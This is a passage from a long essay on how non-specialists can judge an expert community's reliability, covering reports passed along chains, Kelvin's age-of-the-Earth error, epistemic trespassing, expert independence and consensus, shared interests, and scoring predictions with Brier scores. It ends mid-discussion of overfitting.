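An outsider can begin by listing the fields that supply a community's methods and the fields that use its results. In radiocarbon dating, for example, laboratories measure the radioactive carbon left in old wood or bone to estimate when the plant or animal died. Physicists supply the rate of decay, chemists the methods for cleaning samples, and statisticians the margins of error. Archaeologists and geologists use the dates.

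The outsider then looks for what people in those fields say about the work. A textbook or review article from a neighbouring field is usually a better guide than one vocal critic, who may be unrepresentative. The outsider may also need to ask a few people directly, as the physicists' silence about Rayleigh suggests. It helps to ask about a particular step, such as whether the decay rate is constant, because a physicist asked about "radiocarbon dating" in general may only repeat its reputation.

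A non-specialist can also check whether the neighbours rely on the work in a way that would expose mistakes. Archaeologists use radiocarbon dates, for example, and can sometimes check them against written records or, for wood, tree rings. Researchers using tree rings found that many older radiocarbon dates were wrong by centuries, and laboratories now correct for this. Archaeologists' continued use of the corrected dates is good evidence that the dates are reliable, because archaeologists have other ways of discovering errors.

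Use without such a test counts for much less. Nurses in many hospitals used therapeutic touch, but their patients could feel better whether or not anyone had sensed an energy field. Users in another discipline can also be out of date. Nissani quotes a complaint from 1969 that many sociologists long kept taking their picture of the Protestant Reformation from Max Weber, although historians had abandoned his theories. Sociologists had also kept using Ruth Benedict's descriptions of "primitive" societies after anthropologists dismissed them as misleading. An outsider who judged these works by how often sociologists cited them, without asking historians or anthropologists, might have thought they were sound.

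### What is lost along a chain

An outsider often hears a neighbour's opinion at third or fourth hand. As an illustration, suppose a yes-or-no verdict on a field passes along a chain in which each link reports correctly 90% of the time and errs equally often in both directions. Two errors cancel out, because reversing a wrong verdict makes it right again. After *n* links, the probability that the outsider hears the correct verdict is

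$$P_n = \frac{1 + 0.8^n}{2}$$

This gives about 76% for three links and 66% for five. With more links it approaches 50%, where the outsider might as well toss a coin. If three independent three-link chains report, and the outsider goes with the majority, he is right about 85% of the time:

$$0.756^3 + 3(0.756)^2(0.244) \approx 0.85$$

A favourable verdict through one link multiplies the odds that the field is sound by 9. A favourable verdict through three links multiplies them by about 3.1, and a favourable majority from the three long chains multiplies them by about 5.7. On these numbers, one person next to the field gives stronger evidence than three long chains, so an outsider with limited time should usually try to find someone closer to the field.

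The 85% figure assumes that the chains are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the truth, an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. If all three instead begin with the same neighbour and separate afterwards, the majority is right about 83% of the time, and adding more chains can never raise this above the neighbour's own 90%. For the same reason, ten newspaper articles based on one chemist's opinion can't be more reliable than the chemist, even though they may look like wide agreement.

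Real errors are unlikely to be symmetric, because people may, for example, soften criticism of colleagues. Suppose each person in a chain passes on a favourable verdict correctly 95% of the time but turns an unfavourable one into a favourable one 30% of the time. After three people have passed the verdict on, a favourable report multiplies the odds that the field is sound by only 1.4, while an unfavourable report divides them by about 3.7, so the unfavourable report deserves more weight. The reverse would hold if these people were rivals who enjoyed repeating criticism.

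### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The best-known warning against trusting neighbours too much comes from the nineteenth century. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated how long the Earth had been cooling. Rock gets hotter with depth, and this temperature gradient becomes gentler near the surface as a hot body cools. If the Earth started at a uniform temperature *T* and lost heat only by conduction through solid rock, its age is

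$$t = \frac{T^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}$$

where *G* is the present gradient and κ measures how readily heat spreads through the rock. Kelvin took *T* as 7,000°F, *G* as 1°F for every 50 feet and κ as 400 square feet a year. These figures give an age of just under 98 million years. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million because the inputs were uncertain, but by 1897 he had narrowed it to between 20 and 40 million.

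Many geologists thought the rocks had needed much longer to form and wear away. But they had no reliable way to measure how long, and many came to accept a figure of around 100 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

An outsider following the procedure above would probably have sided with Kelvin, because heat flow belongs to physics and he was one of the leading physicists of his time. His mathematics was correct, but he wrongly assumed that heat moved through the deep interior as slowly as through surface rock. In 1895 John Perry, an engineer and Kelvin's former assistant, argued that if the interior carried heat outwards more easily, the temperature gradient near the surface would stay steep for much longer, and the Earth could be billions of years old. Kelvin also did not know about radioactivity, which heats rock from within, but Perry's objection explains more of the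 error.

Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age also came out in the tens or low hundreds of millions of years, which made the case look stronger. But he assumed in both calculations that there was no unknown source of heat, so they were not independent.

An outsider in 1880 could have noticed that nobody had observed the Earth's deep interior, that doubling the starting temperature Kelvin assumed would quadruple his estimate of the Earth's age, and that geologists' evidence suggested the Earth was older than he estimated. The outsider could not have worked out the right age from this, but had reason enough to treat the question as open.

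### Epistemic trespassing

Kelvin had the skills to calculate heat flow but lacked evidence about the Earth's interior. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes a similar problem in experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack expertise. Ballantyne argues that expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and that a trespasser may lack either or both. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel prize for chemistry, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers' studies did not find the promised effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

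Specialists who aren't celebrities can trespass on other fields too. Ballantyne uses "hybridized questions" for questions that need evidence or skills from more than one field, such as what caused the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers can all contribute to the answer, and any of them who answers alone risks trespassing. Ballantyne argues that they should lower their confidence unless they have good reason to think that the other fields have nothing relevant to add, that their own evidence is conclusive, or that their skills carry over, which he thinks is rare.

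Research on learning somewhat supports this pessimism about skills. Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high-school students to interpret conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods did better than the students. This fits Polanyi's picture of competence that extends a little beyond a person's own field. But people can also apply familiar methods where they don't fit. In another study Ballantyne describes, researchers told middle-school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and about three-quarters gave a number.

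The accusation of trespassing is less useful when the community's own reliability is in doubt. An astrologer could correctly say that an astronomer lacks training in astrology. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but dismisses their claims because he does not think their methods are reliable. He also warns that people easily decide another field is worthless and seldom know enough about it to be sure. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, an economist who blogs as Noahpinion asks who gave particular groups the right to each intellectual territory, and complains that Ballantyne does not seriously consider the benefits of crossing boundaries. Members of sound and unsound fields alike can accuse critics of trespassing, so the accusation alone is weak evidence against a critic.

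### Telling a competent objection from an overreach

It is usually more informative to ask which step the critic is objecting to and whether the critic's training covers it. Nissani mentions that some biologists at the beginning of the twentieth century expected dominant genes to become more common than recessive ones over time, until the mathematician Hardy corrected them. Suppose a share *p* of the copies of a gene in a population are dominant and the remaining share, *q*, are recessive. If people mate at random, *p*<sup>2</sup> of the children receive two dominant copies and 2*pq* receive one of each. The dominant share in the next generation is therefore

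$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2pq) = p(p+q) = p$$

Dominance alone does not change the share, though mutation, migration, chance or differences in survival could. Biologists had supplied the rules of inheritance, so Hardy only had to do the multiplication.

Hardy's claim is a conditional: "if inheritance works like this, then that follows". Ballantyne counts such claims as part of the expert's own field. Kelvin was also right that if the Earth had cooled by conduction alone from the temperature he assumed, it was about 98 million years old. He overreached when he insisted on that age without adequate evidence for those assumptions. An outsider can often restate an objection as a conditional and ask which specialists know whether the "if" part is true. For instance, chemists may know how vitamin C reacts in a test tube, but it takes trials with patients to find out whether it cures cancer.

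A competent critic should also be able to describe the community's best evidence and explain what is wrong with it. If the critic's evidence is supposed to settle the matter, there should be an explanation of why informed people still disagree. Credentials and past work help show where a critic's competence ends. In *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, Satta (2022) discusses the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts speaking outside their field should say so if listeners might otherwise take their words as expert testimony. Satta thinks expert witnesses must go further and avoid such trespassing altogether. He is fairly optimistic that judges and jurors can often recognise it from a witness's credentials and track record.

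Working with someone from the other field is a further safeguard for a critic. Ballantyne compares it to a right of way across another person's land, though he notes that a critic may struggle to tell whether a collaborator's views are representative. Sokal worked with a psychologist on the positivity ratio, and they did not claim that physics could show what makes people happy.

The community's reply to a critic is also informative. Wisman and Shrira answered Sakaluk with a detail about their scores, which anyone could check by redoing the division and seeing which averages it explained. Healing Touch International's reply to Emily Rosa did not identify a mistake in her test.

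## Weighing arguments, agreement, credentials and interests

Outsiders can see specialists' arguments, agreement, credentials and interests more easily than they can see whether a field's methods work, so they often judge claims by these alone. Some of these are good evidence, but a community whose methods did not work could produce nearly all of them.

### Who answers the objections

Suppose two toxicologists, Ruiz and Lind, disagree in public about whether a pesticide harms bees. Lind rebuts every piece of evidence Ruiz offers, but Ruiz has no rebuttals to hers. According to Goldman, even a listener who can't judge any of the rebuttals can learn something from this exchange. He calls Lind's advantage dialectical superiority and takes it as a fallible sign that she has more information about the question or better methods for using it.

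The listener infers from the way Lind argues that she is the better expert, and then that the better expert is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification. In direct justification, the listener would instead have grounds to accept her premises and see that they support her conclusion. Either step of the inference can go wrong. Lind may argue better only because she prepared better, and in a field like phrenology, knowing more would not make her more likely to be right.

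Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly an expert answers, but he thinks this is a much weaker sign of expertise because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can imitate it. An outsider can remove most of this advantage by reading a written exchange in which both sides had weeks to reply. It helps to follow one objection until one side stops answering it.

A listener doesn't need specialist knowledge to notice when someone repeats a claim after a public refutation without responding to the refutation. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, calls this "dialogic irrationality". In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils intermediate between species. A palaeontologist lists six, running from a four-legged land animal towards modern whales, with progressively smaller hind limbs and nostrils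 higher on the head. The person then repeats that there are no intermediate fossils.

But Anderson also imagines a false reply, that two of the six animals were reptiles. It has the form of a rational response, so it would pass her test. A community with a stock answer to every objection would pass too. The outsider then has to find a part of the answer he can check, such as whether those two animals really were reptiles. Having the last word is also a poor measure, because a crank may have more time to argue than a working scientist.

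Anderson's main real example is a reconstruction, published in 1998 and 1999, of a thousand years of Northern Hemisphere temperatures, which showed an unprecedented recent rise. Two critics attacked it in 2003. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors, but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers published corrected work based on better data, and other scientists found the same recent warming by different methods. Opponents ignored all this and went on alleging fraud. A willingness to correct errors is a much better sign than a record of never admitting any, though someone who merely counted errors might have marked the original researchers down.

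### When a second opinion adds evidence

After hearing two experts disagree, most people want to know what the other experts think. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when more people repeat it.

He proves this with the likelihood ratio. Let X mean that one expert believes a claim H, and Y that a second expert believes it. The ratio for both opinions together is

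$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)}$$

The left-hand fraction measures how strongly one expert's opinion supports the claim on its own, and the right-hand fraction measures how much support the second expert's agreement adds. The right-hand fraction exceeds 1 only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

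As an invented example, suppose an outsider initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an expert asserts such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false.

| Who asserts the claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.67 | 73% |
| Two such experts, conditionally independent | 2.67 × 2.67 ≈ 7.11 | 88% |
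| One expert and a blind follower | 2.67 × 1 = 2.67 | 73% |
| One expert, and a colleague who accepts 90% of the expert's true claims and 60% of the false ones | 2.67 × 1.5 = 4 | 80% |

The follower believes the same things as the expert, so he is exactly as reliable, but his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who repeats the expert's opinion only 40% of the time, but just as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

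A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose one expert and 50 blind followers assert the claim, and two independent experts deny it. If experts are as good at denying false claims as they are at asserting true ones, the ratio is 8/3 × 3/8 × 3/8 = 3/8, and the probability that the claim is true falls to 27%. Similarly, Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to side with them, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on a few leaders.

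The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent until they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagrees, because people who work on the same subject very often share an influence, such as a teacher or a famous paper, even if they have never met.

### Signs that experts reached their opinions separately

Outsiders cannot watch a scientist make up her mind, so it may seem that they could never know whether she did so independently. But Goldman describes two ways in which her agreement can be worth having, and both usually leave some trace. She may have reached the conclusion by a route that bypasses her colleague's, such as a separate experiment. Or she may have listened to his reasons, thought of objections that he had missed, and agreed only after answering them. An outsider can look for several things:

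- Separate data. Ten papers may describe ten groups of patients, or they may all analyse the same group. The methods sections will usually settle this.
- Methods that would go wrong in different ways, such as tree rings and radiocarbon.
- A change of mind. A rival who attacked the claim in print and later accepted it is better evidence than a former student of the person who proposed it.
- Disagreement about other things. If two experts have never differed on anything, one of them may be following the other.
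- Shared mistakes. Two pupils who give the same right answer may both have worked it out, but two who give the same strange wrong answer have probably copied. The psychologists who repeated the figure 2.9013 had clearly not each derived it.

A non-specialist can use past mistakes to estimate roughly how much a colleague's agreement adds to an expert's claim. Suppose an expert endorsed 20 claims that later proved false, and a colleague who considered all of them rejected eight. The colleague accepted 60% of the expert's false claims, as in the last row of the table. If he had accepted all 20, his agreement would add almost no evidence.

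These signs can reveal dependence more reliably than they can rule it out, because two laboratories on different continents may use the same faulty software without knowing it.

Experts can also become less independent by sensibly deferring to one another. In a public discussion between Lewis and Habryka in 2018, Lewis said that people should move their beliefs towards an idealised expert consensus and give their own impressions hardly any extra weight. Habryka worried about information cascades, in which everybody mainly copies everybody else. These can happen among specialists too. A chemist who defers to her colleagues may be right more often than one who does not, but her opinion gives an outsider less new information. The outsider learns more from how she read the data before she knew what the others thought.

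### What credentials certify

A credential partly shows that its holder agrees with the people who granted it, so counting ten doctorates from one department partly means counting that department's opinion ten times. A credential deserves more weight if candidates must do a task that outsiders could see them fail. Pilots, for example, must land an aeroplane to get a licence, whereas people could apparently qualify in therapeutic touch without ever showing that they could sense a nearby hand they couldn't see.

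Anderson gives outsiders a ladder for ranking people who speak on a scientific question. From the bottom, it runs:

1. laypeople;
2. people with a science degree, or a qualification in a distant applied science;
3. scientists with doctorates in other fields;
4. scientists from other fields with relevant skills, such as a statistician judging the statistics;
5. scientists with doctorates in the field;
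6. those who regularly publish research in it;
7. those whose findings other experts use in their own research;
8. the field's leaders, whom colleagues have elected to academies or given major prizes.

She says the weight given to a person's testimony should rise especially steeply over the top three rungs of the ladder. Anyone with a web browser can place most public figures on it in a few minutes, which will often be enough to discount, for example, an engineer's confident claims about vaccines.

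The ladder is reliable only if the field is sound. In phrenology, the people on the top rungs would have been the most committed to the mistake. If the field is in doubt, the statistician on the fourth rung may be the most useful person to consult.

Anderson also asks outsiders to assess honesty and epistemic responsibility, which means being accountable to other inquirers for one's claims. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, quotations taken out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include refusing to share data without a good reason, going to the press before making the case to other experts, and repeating publicly refuted claims without responding to the refutations. They also include promoting crackpot theories on other subjects, or publishing alongside people who do.

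The crackpot test is the least reliable of these. It would have counted against Linus Pauling's excellent chemistry because of his claims about vitamin C. Avoiding peer review is a more useful warning sign, but when the reviewers belong to the community in question, passing peer review has the same weakness as a doctorate.

### When a consensus deserves trust

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and then to accept it even if a few dissent. Laypeople can look for the consensus in reviews of research, surveys of experts and formal statements by bodies such as national academies.

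All three led to the same conclusion when she applied them to climate change. The historian Naomi Oreskes had surveyed papers and found that 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. A survey by Doran and Zimmerman found that 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change thought human activity was a significant cause. Thirty-two national academies endorsed the theory of human-caused warming.

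Opponents of the consensus on climate change had the Oregon Petition, which carried 31,072 signatures. Only 3,697 signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher. Even a petition with better-qualified signers would be weak evidence of what specialists in a field think, because nobody knows how many people saw it and declined to sign.

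The experts who appear in the news are not a fair sample either. The journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, describes a reporter alone on a Sunday shift who needs a quick article about new dietary guidelines and will most likely call a familiar person known for having opinions on the subject. Anderson cites an analysis in which nearly 60% of climate articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested doubt about whether warming was happening or what caused it. The figure was 9% in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland.

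The result of a survey of experts depends on who counts as an expert. Lewis and Habryka use belief in God as an example. Theologians overwhelmingly believe, while philosophers in general lean towards atheism. But philosophers of religion, who have thought about the question most, lean strongly towards belief, at least in the United States. Perhaps the arguments persuaded them, or religious people are more likely to choose that speciality. Lewis warns that people can adjust the definition of an expert until the survey gives the answer they want.

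This weakens one of Anderson's arguments a little. She reports that agreement about global warming rises with expertise, as one would expect if the evidence were convincing. But belief in homeopathy presumably also rises with training in homeopathy. An outsider can tell these cases apart by asking what people believed before they entered the field. Probably few people took up atmospheric physics because they were already sure about global warming. The outsider can also define "expert" before looking at anybody's answers, and check whether a slightly different definition changes the result.

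Oreskes puts more weight on how a community reaches agreement. Harvard University's *Why Trust Science?*, a summary of her book of that name, describes her view that science has no single method and that its claims deserve trust because scientists vet them rigorously. She wants diverse communities to do this vetting and to give different viewpoints a fair hearing. According to Technology and Society's *Book Review*, a consensus in her view deserves less trust the further the community falls short of that ideal.

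Goldman's formula suggests why diversity might help. If scientists with different backgrounds make different mistakes, they are less likely to agree on a falsehood, so their agreement is stronger evidence. But the differences have to be relevant. Panel members from 40 countries could all have trained in the same three departments. Oreskes, in *Why Should We Trust Science?*, describes how the National Academy of Sciences picks review panels with a range of viewpoints, a practice that scholars call the "balancing of bias". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change seeks authors who differ in nationality, race and gender. An outsider should also ask whether these authors differ in their methods and in what they expected to find.

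In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He advises people to look only at this and not try to assess the scientific evidence. He says that no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned.

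Alai points out in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* that the threshold is meant as a sufficient condition, so a claim with less support may still be true. Vickers explains the historical record by saying that science rewards people who find mistakes, so if doubt were still reasonable, more than 5% of scientists would be expressing it. But he admits that scientists can also adopt a view because others hold it, and he ends up relying on the historical record alone. Alai thinks this is not enough, because if social pressure could produce 95% agreement, past successes would be a poor guide to the next case.

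The record is also hard to check. Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met his standard long ago and have survived. He chose them, so they don't rule out a failure rate above about 10%, as 30 survivals in a random sample would. He also says that whenever a widely accepted claim later failed, at least 6% or so of specialists had still disputed it. Nobody surveyed scientists in 1850, so that figure must come from judgements made afterwards. A historian who knows that a theory failed will probably look harder for people who doubted it.

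Vickers has since tried to measure agreement directly. According to Coda Story, an early trial asked scientists about the colour of grass and produced nearly worthless data. Some replied that colour was an objective property of the grass, while others said that only the light was physical. A later survey across 30 institutions in 12 countries asked whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. The question took about ten seconds to answer, and 6,807 scientists responded. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) gives the response rate as 33.9% and calls it the highest ever for a large global survey of scientists.

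Even so, two-thirds did not reply, and this matters when the threshold is as high as 95%. If 99% of those who answer a survey like this agree with a claim, overall agreement is still below 95% when fewer than about 93% of non-respondents agree.

### Interests that a whole field shares

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is sensible to trust the other. Goldman points out that interests can also distort an honest person's opinion. Someone who regularly testifies for defendants has a reputation with future clients to protect, and may come to believe that the defendant is right in most cases.

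Friedberg and colleagues studied published reports on new cancer drugs, some sponsored by nonprofit organisations and others by drug companies. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the nonprofit reports but only 5% of the company ones. The companies' researchers may have slanted their results, but companies may also choose to study drugs that already look promising, or leave disappointing results unpublished. In any of these cases, a favourable conclusion in a company-sponsored report is weaker evidence than it appears, and an unfavourable one deserves particular attention.

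An outsider can discount one interested expert by listening to others. This doesn't work if they all share the interest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everybody in a field would endorse a claim whether or not it was true, perhaps because their funding depends on it. Otherwise they are independent experts like those in the earlier example. If *n* of them all endorse the claim, the likelihood ratio is

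$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8^n + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.3^n + 0.1}$$

If a claim starts at even odds of being true, one expert's endorsement raises the probability to 69%, and three raise it to 82%. But with ten endorsements the probability is only 66%, and with 20 it is 52%. Twenty independent experts who each recognise a true claim 80% of the time would all recognise it only about 1% of the time, so perfect agreement among them is more likely to come from the bias.

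Unanimity is less suspicious when the truth is so plain that every honest expert would accept it. Even then, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.1, or 10, which raises a probability of 50% to 91%. No amount of further agreement from inside the field would help, and the outsider would need evidence that the bias could not have produced.

An outsider can get some idea of how likely a whole field is to be biased by asking whether its researchers have plenty of interesting questions they know how to answer. If they do, an ambitious person can build a career on sound work. If they have run out, or never had a method that worked, they still need grants and publications, and few will announce that their subject has reached a dead end. Nutrition is a worrying case because researchers can seldom control what people eat for 20 years but can easily publish another survey that links a food to a disease.

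It also matters whether governments, companies or political movements care about the answers. Macroeconomics raises both concerns, because nobody can rerun a recession with different tax rates and every political party has a preferred result.

An outsider can use these questions to decide where to look harder, but not to show that a field is unsound. Evolutionary biology and vaccine research arouse strong feelings, yet their main conclusions are secure. High stakes attract biased supporters, but also hostile critics who can expose mistakes. Historical linguists can reconstruct families of languages but have no agreed way to date the deepest branches. They have mostly refused to accept dubious dating methods, although other scientists sometimes publish dates based on them in prestigious journals. It is a good sign when a field's members say that they cannot answer a question everyone wants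 them to answer, or when they reach a conclusion that loses them money or public sympathy.

Outsiders have interests of their own. Anderson describes an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. The credentials were the same whether the author said that global warming posed a high risk or a low one. Among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, 89% accepted the author as a trustworthy expert if he said that the risk was high, and 51% if he said that it was low. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, the figures were 23% and 86%.

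Anderson is right that her criteria are easy to apply, but people who already hold a mistaken opinion need them most and may be the least likely to apply them fairly. One remedy is blinding, which researchers use in trials. A friend can give the outsider each expert's qualifications, funding and replies to critics, with the conclusions removed, and the outsider can decide how much weight each expert deserves before learning which conclusions each one reached.

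## Asking for predictions and scoring them

A prediction lets outsiders compare a claim with an event they can observe, whereas when they weigh arguments, credentials and interests, they are judging the people who make the claim. Goldman thinks that experts' track records, meaning how often their past answers turned out to be true, may be a novice's best evidence about whom to believe.

Specialists whose methods do not work would find it hard to build a good record of predictions. Phrenologists, for example, would have struggled to predict which of twenty strangers would later go to prison. Goldman adds that luck poorly explains many expert successes, because the questions have so many possible answers. A doctor who cures an ailment has picked one medicine out of tens of thousands. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to choose a series of steps from an indefinitely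 long list.

Track records can also make credentials more useful. Goldman thinks that if outsiders have checked that a few people answer well, and those people train others, the trainees plausibly have comparable knowledge and methods, though some experts teach better or certify more strictly than others. A credential is therefore better evidence of expertise if it can be traced to someone with a checked record than if it can be traced only to other credentials.

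### What makes a prediction usable

A prediction is useful to an outsider if it gives a date and an outcome they can observe, and if people without the theory would not expect that outcome. "The new tax will damage the economy" meets none of these conditions. "The national statistics office will report unemployment above 7% for next December" gives a date and an observable outcome. It also meets the third condition if unemployment is now 4% and other forecasters expect it to stay there.

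If a prediction has no date, the forecaster can always say that the event is still coming. If only members of the community can recognise the outcome, as with a claim that a patient's energy field will become smoother, outsiders have to rely on the people they are trying to check.

The need for surprise follows from the likelihood ratio. Suppose an outsider gives a theory a 10% chance of being true, and the theory makes some result 90% likely. If the result would have only a 5% chance of happening were the theory false, then seeing it raises the probability of the theory to

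$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67$$

If people without the theory already gave the result an 85% chance, the same calculation raises the theory's probability only from 10% to less than 11%, so the successful prediction is hardly worth reporting. Failure would also count less against the theory, lowering its probability to about 7%, whereas failure of the surprising prediction would lower it to about 1%.

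An outsider can estimate how surprising a result is by asking people who reject the theory what they expect, or by looking up how often such results occur. An astrologer who predicts an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more somewhere in the world next month will almost certainly be right, because more than a hundred occur in a typical year.

The philosopher Karl Popper is the best-known advocate of risky predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how he came to regard Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis as pseudosciences, because their supporters could adjust them to explain any event. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that starlight passing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice what physicists could get from Newton's theory. Astronomers could measure the bending during the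 solar eclipse of 1919, and they might have found a different figure. Popper would have rejected the arithmetic above, because he denied that evidence could make a theory probable, but he and a Bayesian would ask a field for the same kind of prediction.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

An outsider needs a way of adding up many forecasts, which is easier if forecasters give probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If *f* is the probability a forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, the score over *N* forecasts is

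$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original version adds the squares for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on yes-or-no questions, so anyone comparing published scores should check which version the researchers used.)

Suppose two hydrologists forecast whether each of five towns will flood this year.

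| Town | Flooded? | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| B | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| C | No | 70% | 0.49 | 100% | 1 |
| D | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| E | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.118 | | 0.20 |

Both expected floods in A, B and C, so both were right about four towns out of five. The bold hydrologist has a much worse score because she was certain that town C would flood, and it didn't. Someone who knew only that 40% of such towns flood in a typical year, and predicted 40% for each, would score 0.24, which is not much worse than hers.

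Forecasters cannot expect to improve a Brier score by exaggerating. If a forecaster really believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *f*, the score she should expect is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when *f* equals *q*, so her best policy is to announce what she believes.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% claims come true about 70% of the time. Calibration does not require much knowledge. In a place where it rains on 31 days out of 100, someone who says "31%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.21. A second forecaster says 80% on 30 of those days, and it rains on 24 of them. She says 10% on the other 70, and it rains on 7. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores better, at 0.11, because she can tell wet days from dry ones.

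Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes 20 claims at 70% should get about 14 right, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, and anybody can get a perfect score of 0 by forecasting that the Sun will rise. An outsider should therefore compare forecasters with each other on the same questions, or with a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

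A non-specialist also needs to see the forecasts that failed. If 1,000 people toss coins to guess whether the stock market will rise or fall in each of ten months, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them will be right every time. That person's record looks superb to anyone who doesn't see the other 999. Mendeleev is famous for predicting new chemical elements that were later discovered, but he also predicted two elements lighter than hydrogen that do not exist.

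### Whether predicting a fact counts for more than explaining it

Specialists often explain things that have already happened. Philosophers call building a theory to fit known facts "accommodation," and they have argued for centuries about whether a fact supports a theory less if the theorist already knew it. It is not obvious why it would, since the theory and the fact are the same whichever came first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were suited "to impress the ignorant vulgar" and was surprised that scientists cared about them. John Maynard Keynes thought the advantage of prediction was imaginary. He attributed the apparent advantage to the other reasons people usually have for a hypothesis they propose before seeing the data.

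The philosopher Patrick Maher used a story about a coin to argue that prediction does matter. A man watches 99 tosses, which come out in no apparent order, then recites the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. A woman writes down 100 results before the first toss, and her first 99 turn out to be right. She has also written "heads" for the last toss, and most people would trust her far more than him. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2<sup>99</sup>, or about 1 in 600 billion billion billion. Even someone who had put the odds at a billion to one against her having a reliable method should now be almost certain that she has one. The man has given no evidence that he can predict anything, because he had already seen the results he recited.

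Marc Lange changed the story so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Both people now say the next will be tails, and it no longer seems to matter much who spoke first, because anyone can see the pattern. So a successful prediction helps most when the listener cannot judge whether the theory is coherent, as outsiders usually cannot.

Roger White compares a theorist aiming at the truth to an archer whose aim may or may not be good. If the theorist designed her theory to fit a fact, that is enough to explain why it fits. If she didn't, a good explanation is that her way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones. White thinks this difference would matter even to fully informed scientists, because they don't know exactly how reliable their own methods and instruments are. Outsiders know much less about that reliability, so they can learn more from a successful prediction.

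Eric Barnes thinks that what a scientist relied on when she publicly endorsed a theory matters more than how she built it. Suppose a theory implies a certain result, and a chemist announces that the theory is probably true without relying on any observation of that result. Her announcement suggests that she has other reasons for believing the theory. If the result is then confirmed, listeners gain evidence that those reasons are good, and they learn more the more strongly she endorsed the theory.

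Mendeleev is Barnes's main example. In 1871 Mendeleev described an undiscovered element with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. In 1886 chemists found germanium, which has an atomic weight of 72.6 and a density of 5.3. Barnes argues that successes like this gave other chemists evidence for Mendeleev's background beliefs and methods that the facts he had built his theory to fit could not provide. But historians disagree about what persuaded the chemists. Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field* that striking predictions and elegant explanations of known facts often arrived together, so it is hard to tell which impressed people at the time.

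A more practical worry about accommodation is overfitting, which Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, treat as the key to the problem. Measurements contain errors. A researcher with 20 points on a graph can nearly always find a curve complicated enough to pass through all of them, but the curve will follow the errors as well as the real pattern, and it will predict new points badly. Statisticians can allow for this with the Akaike information criterion, which takes the logarithm of how probable the best-fitting curve makes the data and subtracts the number of adjustable quantities, *k*:

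$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve}) - k$$

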